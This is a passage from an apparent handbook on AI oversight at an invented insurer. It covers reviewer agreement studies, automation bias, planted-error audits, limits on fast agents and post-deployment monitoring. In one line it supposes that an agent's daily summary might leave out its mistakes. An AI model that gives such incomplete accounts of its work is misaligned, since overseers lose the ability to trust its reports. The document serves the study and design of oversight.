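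The raters agreed most on documents (0.73) and least on AI risks (0.61), the category that takes the most judgment. Agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, so one or two pairs agreed rather weakly, which the overall figure doesn't show. The raters had practiced on 21 of the 87 requirements and discussed their differences before classifying the full set, which probably raised their agreement.

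Sorting sentences of a law is easier than judging a system. When Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues asked their five experts for the risk level of a hiring tool, all five chose high-risk. The experts disagreed about the other system, a tool that outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics. Three considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one couldn't tell. Two of the five said the documentation didn't support the rule on which the software had based its answer. Calling the developer might improve agreement more in this case than any training of reviewers.

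### Ethics committees that judged the same research

Committees that approve medical research have faced this problem for decades, and researchers have tested their consistency by giving them identical applications. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues had three English committees judge the same 18 applications. All three gave the same decision on 11. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.29, with a 95 percent range from −0.06 to 0.73, so the study is too small to estimate the level of agreement precisely.

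Ten of the 11 matching decisions were "provisional", which means that the committee wanted changes or more information. Committees can agree on that and still want quite different changes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) found this in the minutes of exercises in which many committees reviewed the same project. In one exercise, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavorable one. Together they raised 130 different points, only eight of which came up in more than half of the committees. It wasn't clear from the minutes why some had refused the trial and others hadn't.

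Those committees knew they were taking part in an exercise. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and colleagues avoided this by submitting one trial to 12 committees whose members didn't know about the duplicates. Nine eventually approved it and three refused. All three objected to enrolling premature babies by default and leaving parents to opt out. A better form wouldn't have removed this moral disagreement.

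### Conference papers with two panels

The organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have twice sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23 percent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35 percent, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.35. In both years, a second committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers the first one accepted.

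The 2021 figure slightly overstates how consistent the committees were, because it counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on about 27 percent.

The most worrying result for an oversight body is that two sets of committees rarely flagged the same papers for a separate ethics review. One set flagged 23 papers and the other 22, and only three papers were on both lists. Because flags were so rare, the committees still agreed on about 96 percent of papers, but their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only about 0.11. Asking departments to "refer systems that raise ethical concerns" would probably work no better.

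### Noise audits

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a noise audit of underwriters and claims adjusters. Such an audit measures how much people's answers differ, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the procedure in the 2016 article of the same name. Managers at two financial companies wrote the case files themselves, which made it harder for them to dismiss the results. About 70 employees at one company and 50 at the other spent half a day putting a dollar value on two to four cases. They all did so on the same day, and nobody told them the exercise was about reliability. The researchers compared each pair of employees by dividing the difference between the two employees' figures by the average of those figures. Values of $600 and $1,000, for example, differ by 50 percent.

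Executives had expected differences of 5 to 10 percent, but the differences averaged 48 percent at one company and 60 percent at the other. Among employees with at least five years in the job, the averages were 46 and 62 percent, so experience hardly helped. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people in most jobs rarely find out quickly whether a judgment was right. Reviewers of AI systems are in the same position, because a bad approval may not cause visible harm for years.

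The same person may also judge the same thing differently at different times. Software developers who estimated the same task on two days gave figures that differed by 71 percent on average. An oversight body can test for this inconsistency by giving a reviewer one of her own old cases with the names changed.

The invented insurer could run a noise audit with the seven members of its oversight body and their seven deputies. Each would read the same four files and write down a verdict on each one without consulting the others. Suppose nine approve a system and five refuse it. Of the 91 possible pairs among the 14 people, 9 × 5 = 45 would disagree, so two people picked at random would disagree about half the time. The decision on the system could then depend on which members were absent.

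### Scales anchored by examples

Most of these studies measured disagreement but did not compare reviewers with and without a remedy. They still give some idea of what is likely to help.

A scale from 0 to 3 means little until reviewers know what a 2 looks like. The invented insurer attaches a case to each level of its scale for the severity of harm:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody outside the team notices | The handbook search finds the wrong page |
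| 1 | Somebody loses a little time | The chatbot gives the wrong opening hours |
| 2 | Somebody loses money or waits for it, and the company can put this right | The claims tool delays a valid payment by two weeks |
| 3 | Somebody loses something that is hard to restore | The CV-screening tool hides a good applicant, who never learns why |

Reviewers can still give different scores when every level of a scale is described in words. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used such a scale, and one expert gave every requirement a 5 for correctness while two others mostly gave 4. Concrete examples should help more than descriptions alone, and Schnitzer and colleagues recommended pairing them with the legal definitions in their classification tool.

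But a mistake in an example can spread to other verdicts. The guideline that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues gave their experts included an example whose right answer was "not specific to this system". They suspect that both the experts and a language model copied that answer for similar requirements. Somebody should therefore check the examples more carefully than ordinary verdicts.

Organizations can also correct for strict and lenient reviewers, as the NeurIPS organizers do. Cortes and Lawrence split the variation in the 2014 scores into three parts. Quality that all the reviewers recognized accounted for 1.28 units, and each reviewer's individual opinion of a paper accounted for 1.27. Differences in how strict reviewers were in general accounted for only 0.24, or 9 percent of the total. Adjusting for strictness is therefore worthwhile but leaves most of the disagreement in place.

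### Scores before discussion

If the chair speaks first, the other members may adjust their views without noticing. Writing down scores before the meeting helps members keep their own judgment and lets the chair see at once where they disagree.

Discussion can make a verdict look more reliable than it is. At NeurIPS in 2021, two separate committees scored the same papers, and the correlation between their average scores barely rose after authors and reviewers discussed the papers, from 0.575 to 0.586. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts.

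Discussion with the researchers helped the ethics committees that reviewed the trial with premature babies. Ten of the 12 asked for a written response, and eight of those ten then approved the trial. At the invented insurer, members therefore score a system, question the people who want to use it and score it again. The minutes record both sets of scores, so anyone can see which answers changed the verdict.

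### Practice cases

The four raters who sorted the AI Act's requirements classified their 21 practice items independently, compared the results and rewrote their instructions. They repeated this until kappa reached at least 0.61 for every category. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues don't report the raters' initial agreement, so it's unclear how much the practice improved it. The method still has an advantage over a lecture, because each round shows which instructions people interpret differently.

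The invented insurer can do the same with ten old cases, including some that it refused. A new reviewer classifies them before she sees the recorded verdicts. If she disagrees with one, the old verdict may need correcting.

England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates the country's research ethics committees, regularly has them review shared cases. It sends the committees the results and uses these to plan their training. Trace and Kolstoe noticed that committees seemed to behave differently when they knew about the exercise, with some raising far more points than usual and others surprisingly few. Practice cases are useful for training, but they are a poor guide to how committees normally work.

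### A second review of a sample

The surest way to find out how reviewers judge real cases is to have some cases reviewed again by a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict. NeurIPS went further and didn't tell the committees that any papers were being reviewed twice.

If the invented insurer repeated a tenth of its reviews each year, it would re-review two high-tier, three middle-tier and six low-tier systems, which would take 107 hours. Eleven systems are far too few for a meaningful kappa, because its uncertainty range would run from below zero to 1. The insurer would have to pool several years of results, and some of the reviewers would have left by then.

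Individual disagreements are useful right away. The NeurIPS organizers ultimately rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. An oversight body must also decide beforehand which verdict counts when reviewers disagree. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee accepted it and nobody found a fatal flaw. That suits a conference, where a weak paper does little damage. The invented insurer applies the stricter verdict until the oversight body settles the disagreement.

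### A searchable record of past decisions

Reviewers can build on how colleagues treated similar systems if they can search past reviews by the facts of the case. For example, a reviewer assessing a tool that sorts complaints should be able to search for "ranks people before anyone reads their file" and find a past review of a CV-screening tool.

The record has to contain the reasons as well as the verdict, because the ethics committees often reached the same verdict for different reasons. A form doesn't guarantee that the reasons are recorded clearly. The Health Research Authority gave its committees a template for minutes with ten headings, but Trace and Kolstoe found that committees often wrote "no issues" under a heading and raised an issue on the same subject elsewhere. A short paragraph on what decided the case and what would have changed the verdict is probably more useful than a template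 with ten headings.

Reviewers who follow earlier decisions can also repeat earlier mistakes. So at the hypothetical insurer, a reviewer may depart from an earlier decision if she writes down why. The oversight body then decides whether to review the earlier system again.

### Fixed rules

Kahneman and colleagues suggest the more radical remedy of replacing judgment with a formula. A simple formula gives equal weight to six to eight relevant facts. In several hundred comparisons, formulas were more accurate than professionals about half the time and roughly as accurate in most of the rest.

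The invented insurer's tier rules are similar, but verdicts are harder to reduce to rules. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* describes a dilemma for research ethics committees. A rule-like procedure makes their decisions consistent but excludes many morally relevant facts, and the discretion they need to consider those facts makes their decisions inconsistent. It seems reasonable for an oversight body to use strict rules for the tier, where a mistake mostly wastes review time, and to leave more room for judgment in the verdict.

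### A language model as second reader

A language model can read every submission in minutes, which no second human reviewer will do. The question is whether its opinion adds anything.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had a model, Claude Opus 5.5, rate the same 37 requirements that their experts rated. It matched the experts' majority on all 37 for both correctness and completeness, but a program that rated everything as good would have done the same, because the majority found nothing incorrect or incomplete. For clarity, the model matched the majority on 31 requirements, while that program would have matched it on 35. The model also rated as clear the only two requirements that most experts found unclear, both of which were very long.

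This doesn't show that the model is a bad reviewer, because the sample contained too few faulty requirements to be much of a test of whether it could find them. More encouragingly, the model marked seven requirements as not specific to the system in question, including all six that at least one expert had marked that way. The model could therefore be useful for finding cases on which people are likely to disagree, although the model and the experts may have been following the same worked example.

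An organization would waste a lot of review time if it automatically adopted overly strict verdicts, like those of the small model that Davvetas and colleagues tested.

The invented insurer shows the model's opinion to reviewers only after they have recorded their own. If the two differ, a person looks again. Before relying on the model, the insurer should test it on old submissions that include many known failures, running each one several times to see whether the answer changes. Two copies of one model shouldn't count as two reviewers, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. For that reason, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used models from different companies to write the requirements and to check them.

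### Why reviewers can agree and all be wrong

Kappa measures whether reviewers agree, but they can agree for bad reasons. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but worthless. When they compared the scores of accepted papers with the number of citations seven years later, they found practically no correlation (0.05). Among rejected papers, better scores went with more citations, so the reviewers were apparently better at recognizing weak work than at ranking good work. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but an oversight body often doesn't have even an imperfect measure to check its verdicts against.

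Similar reviewers tend to make similar mistakes. The four raters of the AI Act's requirements all worked at the same company and had backgrounds in AI, and Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues warn that the raters' agreement shows consistency and not correctness. In the study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, five experts found almost every requirement clear. A sixth, who returned only part of the work, gave low marks for clarity to 9 of 17 requirements. Each of the other five gave low marks to at most one of those 17.

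Reviewers also share their sources, so they can make the same mistake. Suppose a department at the invented insurer describes a tool as "mail sorting" when it actually decides which complaints a person ever reads. Both reviewers read this entry without checking the logs and put the tool in the low tier, and their agreement raises kappa. A third reviewer with the same entry would very likely agree, but a customer-service employee who knows what happens to the unread complaints would disagree.

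Pushing for agreement can make this worse. Cortes and Lawrence note that if errors are inevitable, some variation may be preferable, because it keeps a group from making the same error about one type of paper every time. If every reviewer at the insurer learns from the same practice cases that tools that don't make the final decision are harmless, the "mail sorting" tool and all others like it will pass. The insurer therefore includes a data protection lawyer and someone from the affected department in its practice sessions, and records every dissent, including those that lost the vote.

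## The people who watch each system in daily use

When reviewers approve a bad system, its overseer is the person most likely to notice. At the invented insurer, a recruiter might see that the CV-screening tool has ranked a well-qualified accountant 80th. Research gives good reasons to doubt that overseers reliably notice such errors, and some evidence about what helps them do so.

### What an overseer needs

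According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can change the output or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that colleagues always ignore.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognize a risk and choose a remedy.
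- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out, which is difficult if she is exhausted or the task is so dull that her mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk.

A lack of time undermines the first two conditions. A recruiter with ten seconds per CV can't learn enough to disagree with the tool's ranking. If the tool sends rejection letters overnight, she may also be too late to change anything.

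Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. Overseers may sense when these conditions are missing. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash.

Fitting intentions can weaken even in a conscientious overseer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates but also correct unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

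### Green's critique

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasized human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that such policies have two flaws.

Most evidence suggests people can't oversee AI systems in the way policies expect. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve every output. Giving people real discretion often doesn't help either. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. US judges often made the opposite mistake and detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

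The second flaw is that these policies create a false sense of security. An agency may buy a poor tool because a person will check it, and both the agency and the vendor face less pressure when it causes harm. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green's proposed remedy is to require evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do so.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". They recommend asking what effect the human has and what evidence supports it. An oversight body could put both questions on its review form.

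Green's evidence is mixed. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also reports mixed results. An analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but analyses of the first randomized trial reported a null result. Several studies found that judges often override the AI, so frequent overriding doesn't prove that oversight is working.

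### How often a wrong answer misleads people

In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians examine 200 knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician did this once with an AI tool and once without it, in random order and two weeks apart. The tool raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent.

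The clinicians still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 diagnoses with the tool. In 132 of these (45.5 percent), the clinician had been right without the tool but gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's wrong one. The researchers attributed these mistakes to automation bias.

The 45.5 percent is a share of the mistakes that remained, not of all diagnoses. The tool corrected 833 mistakes, more than six times as many as it caused. A more useful figure for an oversight body is probably how often clinicians who had been right on their own switched to a wrong diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This happened in about 24 percent of roughly 560 cases. Some of these may have been ordinary changes of mind, because about 60 diagnoses went from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong.

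Before the test, the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the tool completely. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the tool had misled them. An oversight body therefore can't rely on overseers to recognize their own automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with 27 radiologists that found a much larger effect. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. A real product that was wrong in 30 percent of cases would probably soon lose radiologists' trust, so these figures don't show how often such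 mistakes happen in hospitals.

Human oversight also did little to prevent discrimination in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. They followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The European Commission (2025), whose researchers ran the experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. The invented insurer will therefore probably achieve more by testing its CV-screening tool for differences between groups than by telling recruiters to watch for bias.

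### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. The same researchers covered newer studies, all with generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Both analyses compare people who use AI with people alone, and with whichever of the two performed better alone. The differences below are in standard deviations:

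| Analysis | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, 106 experiments | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026, 420 papers | +0.53 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The second comparison in the 2026 analysis uses only 171 of its 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

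The 2024 analysis found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, people with the final say tended to make its results worse. In one set of experiments, people identified birds in pictures with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI.

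This complicates human oversight, because as AI improves, more overseers will be less capable than the systems they watch. Organizations may still have reason to keep them, because the experiments measured things like average accuracy, while an overseer's main job is to prevent harm. An overseer who wrongly overrides ten small decisions but stops one disastrous one may well be worth having. The pattern also has exceptions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the AI was right about 91 percent of the time, more often than the average clinician, yet combining the two was more accurate than either alone.

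### What better design can fix

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Defenders of oversight can therefore reply that researchers have mostly tested one rather poor arrangement. Several alternatives exist, and the evidence on them varies in quality.

One option is to have the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. This was associated with better results in the 2026 analysis, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that it may not have caused them. Their 2024 analysis included only three such experiments and couldn't settle the question.

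The software can also withhold the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues simulated this with their study's data and calculated that it would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 percent, assuming that clinicians would give the same answers as in the round without AI. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI. The CV-screening tool could, for example, leave a badly scanned CV unranked, so that a recruiter has to read it.

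A third option is to have overseers form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to reduce the AI's influence somewhat, but people like such systems less. This approach also takes longer.

It is less certain that explanations of the AI's output help. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people improved more when the AI explained its output.

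The reply is therefore partly right. Some arrangements clearly work better than others, and a few produce better results than either the person or the AI system alone. But most of the evidence comes from short experiments, and a well-designed screen is not enough to show that a particular overseer is effective.

### Months of the same work

Overseers in real jobs have to stay attentive for months. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

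A longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight university tutors for three months. Each week they had to review at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and didn't know whether their comments changed anything. They were also unsure what counted as a good answer. One tutor noticed that he had judged something to be a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another.

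The researchers then changed the interface and used the tutors' comments to adjust the assistant. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and tutors liked being able to share examples with one another, but they remained uncertain about their impact. An organization can address that uncertainty with little effort by telling overseers what happened to the problems they reported. The study used a small sample of eight people and measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught.

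### One standard for every overseer

The oversight body can't give every overseer the same task, but it can apply the same rules to all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override the system, practice on cases where it was wrong, and suffer no career penalty for slowing things down. The invented insurer's standard looks like this:

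| Subject | Rule for every overseer | CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Role | One named person is responsible for each check, with a deputy for absences. Her pay doesn't depend on how quickly the department works. | A former recruiter who now works in compliance |
| Training | She practices on known errors before she starts and once a year after that. | 30 CVs that the tool ranked wrongly in tests |
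| Caseload | The oversight body times careful checks and sets a limit. | 20 low-ranked CVs a week, at six minutes each |
| Override record | She records every verdict and a short reason, whether or not she agrees with the system. | She writes down her own view before she sees the rank |
| Feedback | The system's owner tells her within a month what changed. | Human resources reports which applicants got an interview |
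| Planted errors | A reviewer mixes known errors with her normal cases. | 50 a year |

The rule about one responsible person is there because two official overseers could each leave a problem to the other, as Gaube and colleagues noticed in their hiring example. The override record also covers cases where the overseer agrees with the system, because Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers may avoid overriding a system if only overrides require a report.

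The records also show when a caseload is unrealistic. If the overseer approves 20 CVs in ten minutes, she either has too little time or doesn't take the task seriously, and her manager should find out which.

### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias is hard to establish when nobody knows what the right outcome would have been. This is common in hiring, because a company rarely learns how good a rejected applicant would have been. With a planted error, the reviewer knows the right answer in advance.

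At the invented insurer, about 4,000 applicants a year rank below 30th place, and no recruiter reads their CVs. The overseer reads a random sample of 800. Over the year, a reviewer adds 50 fictional CVs that clearly deserve an interview but carry a low rank. The overseer knows about these tests but can't tell which CVs are fictional. A colleague removes the fictional applicants before anyone sends invitations.

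The overseer catches 38 of the 50 planted errors, or 76 percent. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval runs from about 63 to 86 percent, so the oversight body couldn't be confident that she meets a minimum of 70 percent if it had set one. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 70 to 81 percent, but one CV in five would then be fictional and she would probably become more alert than usual.

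The types of error she misses are more useful than the total:

| Planted error | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The tool overlooked a required qualification | 20 | 19 |
| The tool penalized a career break | 15 | 12 |
| The tool misread a foreign degree | 15 | 7 |

The overseer needs a guide to foreign degrees more than she needs a general course on automation bias.

The oversight body must also count false alarms, since an overseer who objected to every ranking would catch all 50 errors. If the results affected her pay, she would have a reason to do so.

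A catch rate applies only to the cases an overseer looks at. Suppose 2 percent of the 4,000 low-ranked applicants, or 80 people, deserve an interview. The overseer's sample contains about 16 of them and she catches about 12, so about 68 deserving applicants still get no interview. Her work is therefore most valuable if someone uses those 12 cases to correct the tool.

Planted errors also cover only the kinds of error reviewers have thought of, and they can't replace comparisons between whole groups of applicants. If 50 convincing cases take 15 hours to write, writing 50 for each of the 20 high-tier systems would take 300 hours a year, compared with 1,070 hours for one full round of reviews. The invented insurer could start with the systems whose errors are hardest to reverse.

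### Agents that act faster than people can check

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the usual models of oversight assume that a system produces an output and a person then considers it. But an agent may send a letter or change a record before anyone looks. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible when several agents work together.

Suppose the complaints agent at the invented insurer answers 900 messages a day. At two minutes each, checking every reply would take 30 hours. If the company required an employee to approve each one, she would soon be approving replies without reading them. Faas and colleagues note that such routine approval provides no oversight.

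People can oversee a system beforehand by limiting what it may do, during operation, or afterwards by reviewing its logs. For a fast agent, oversight has to rely mostly on the limits and the logs.

Checking replies after they are sent can take days to reveal a problem. If 1 percent of the agent's replies are harmful, it sends nine harmful replies a day. An overseer who reads a random 60 replies each day has about a 46 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply on the first day, and about a 96 percent chance within five days. By then, 45 customers have received one. She should also read the agent's actual messages, because its daily summary might leave out the mistakes.

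So the limits set beforehand matter most. The agent at the invented insurer can't make payments or change records, and it passes on any message that mentions an illness, a death or a lawyer. An employee handles these messages, which are few enough to read properly. This also divides the work between the agent and the employee, and division of labor was associated with better results in the 2026 analysis.

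The company can also delay the agent's replies. Suppose a fault makes every reply wrong, and the overseer needs 45 minutes to notice it and stop the agent. Without a delay, 75 wrong replies reach customers. If each reply waits 30 minutes before it goes out, only 25 reach them, and she can delete the rest. The overseer should practice stopping the agent every few months, because a stop button that nobody has tried may not work.

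Software can stop an agent that sends far more messages than usual, and a second AI model can pick out suspicious replies for the overseer to read. She still needs to read a random sample of replies, and reviewers should plant errors to test both her and the second model. Some agents can take harmful, irreversible actions too fast for these checks to stop. The oversight body should reject such agents or remove their ability to take those actions.

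## Monitoring, repeat reviews and incidents after approval

An AI system and its surroundings both change after the review, so even an overseer who does her job well can end up watching a different system from the one the oversight body approved.

### Why an approval goes out of date

A tool's flags can become less reliable even when only the data change. In the test on 5,000 past claims, the invented insurer's new claims tool caught 85 percent of the invalid ones, and 54 percent of its flags were correct. Suppose clinics then start sending fewer duplicate invoices, and the share of invalid claims falls from 4 to 2 percent. With the same error rates, 5,000 claims now produce 85 correct flags and 147 wrong ones, so only 37 percent are correct. Handlers now see mostly false alarms and may stop taking the flags seriously. Ngwu warns of the same effect when general practices use a specialist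 hospital's heart-screening threshold, because fewer of their patients have the disease.

Suppliers also change their products, sometimes without openly saying so. Fortune (2026) reports that developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse. The company also apologized for hidden safeguards in its model Claude Fable 5 and decided to make them visible. The invented insurer's engineers would see the same product name before and after such a change.

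A customer can protect itself by repeating a fixed test. The insurer already has 300 real questions for its chatbot and allows at most three wrong answers. If the chatbot gets two wrong in May and nine in June, the insurer should call the vendor, even if the vendor hasn't announced an update.

Users also find new purposes for a system. Managers at the insurer might notice that the claims tool often flags invoices from certain clinics, and start using the flags to decide which clinics to stop working with. The oversight body tested whether the tool finds invalid claims, but that test doesn't show whether it judges clinics fairly.

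Agents can gain new permissions after approval. The insurer's complaints agent could not make payments when the oversight body approved it. If an administrator later lets it refund up to €50, it could pay out money by mistake in any of its 900 daily replies. Granting the permission may take only one click in a settings menu, so the IT department should block new permissions that have no approval number.

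### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

A local check can show how far a deployed model's performance falls short of its maker's figures. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted a model made by the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine.

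One common measure of such models is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the value was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent). It flagged 18 percent of all hospital stays, and only about one flag in eight was correct.

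The researchers used old records, and another threshold would have changed the mix of missed cases and false alarms. But the comparison needs little more than the scores and the eventual diagnoses, so a hospital that keeps both could repeat it every few months.

### A monitoring plan, step by step

In a monitoring plan, an organization decides what to measure, which results call for action, whom to tell and who may stop the system. Any legal duties to monitor and report also apply.

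The claims department starts with the harmful errors identified in the review and works out how it would notice them in daily use. A handler examines every flagged claim, so wrong flags are easy to count. Missed invalid claims are much harder to notice because the company normally pays unflagged claims without checking them, so a handler also examines a random sample of 400 unflagged claims each quarter.

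The next step is to set limits. A warning limit calls for an explanation, and a stop limit means the tool goes off:

| Measure | How often | Warning limit | Stop limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims that the tool wrongly flags | Monthly | More than 4% | More than 6% |
| The same, in any customer group | Quarterly | More than 6% | More than 12% |
| Invalid claims among 400 unflagged ones | Quarterly | 6 or more | 12 or more |
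| Time until a handler examines a flagged claim | Weekly | More than 2 working days | More than 5 working days |
| Share of flags that handlers confirm | Monthly | More than 80% | None |
| Foreign invoices that reach the tool | Daily | None | 1 or more |

The limit of six is based on how many invalid claims the sample should contain. If the tool still catches 85 percent of invalid claims, about 0.6 percent of unflagged claims are invalid, and the sample should contain two or three. Six or more would turn up by chance only about 5 percent of the time. If the catch rate had fallen to 50 percent, the sample should contain about eight, and the department would see six or more about 84 percent of the time. At six minutes per claim, this check takes 40 hours a quarter. That is a lot of time to spend on one tool, but it is reasonable because this tool determines who waits for money.

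The limit on confirmed flags is there because handlers who suddenly confirm 90 percent of flags may well have stopped checking them. In the tests, only about half of the flags were correct.

With enough limits, some will be exceeded by chance. A customer group with 100 valid claims a quarter and a true rate of wrong flags of 3 percent will have seven or more wrong flags in about 3 percent of quarters. With ten such groups, the department gets at least one false alarm in about 27 percent of quarters. A warning therefore leads to a closer look, not straight to a suspension.

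Warnings go to the head of claims and the reviewer who handled the case, who have ten working days to explain the result. If the figures cross a stop limit, the chair of the oversight body is told the same day. The charter lets certain members suspend a system, and the plan also lets the tool's overseer switch it off first and explain afterwards. As Ngwu points out, governance works only if somebody has both the information and the authority to act. Instead of suspending the tool, the department can adjust its threshold, narrow its use or change the work around it.

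People may also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks the company trains its models on. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. At the invented insurer, the head of claims can't dismiss a warning without the reviewer's agreement.

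### Repeat reviews: fixed dates and triggers

The following changes set off a repeat review at the invented insurer:

- the supplier replaces or retrains the model, or the results of a fixed test get clearly worse;
- a department wants to use the system for a new purpose or on new groups of people;
- the input data change, for instance because of a new claims form;
- an agent gains a permission or a connection to another system;
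- the human check gets weaker, for instance because the department loses half its handlers;
- the system crosses a stop limit, or an incident happens in it or in a similar system;
- the law changes the system's class.

A repeat review needn't cover everything the first one did. Ngwu, who gives a similar list of triggers for hospitals, calls for reassessment in proportion to the change. If a system has to handle a new claims form, a reviewer might rerun the old test in a day, but using the system for a new purpose requires a new impact assessment.

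Triggers prompt a review quickly, but only if somebody notices a change and realizes that it matters. The manager who starts using flags to judge clinics probably won't think of it as a new purpose. Reviews on fixed dates avoid this problem, but they are slow to catch changes. If reviews are a year apart and changes come at random times, a changed system runs for six months on average before its next review. Much of the review time also goes to systems that haven't changed.

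The insurer therefore uses both scheduled and triggered reviews. It reviews high-tier systems every year, middle-tier systems every two years and low-tier systems every three years, which takes 800 + 120 + 10 = 930 hours a year. Thirty triggered reviews at an average of eight hours add 240. If one full-time reviewer has 1,500 hours a year, that leaves 330 for new systems, or about eight full reviews. If a department plans to introduce a dozen high-tier tools next year, the insurer should tell it now that there won't be time to review them all.

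At UW Health, each tool's subcommittee keeps meeting after launch, at intervals that suit the tool. Liao and colleagues report that this monitoring has led the hospital group to replace older versions with better ones, such as a retrained model. They don't say how much better the new versions were.

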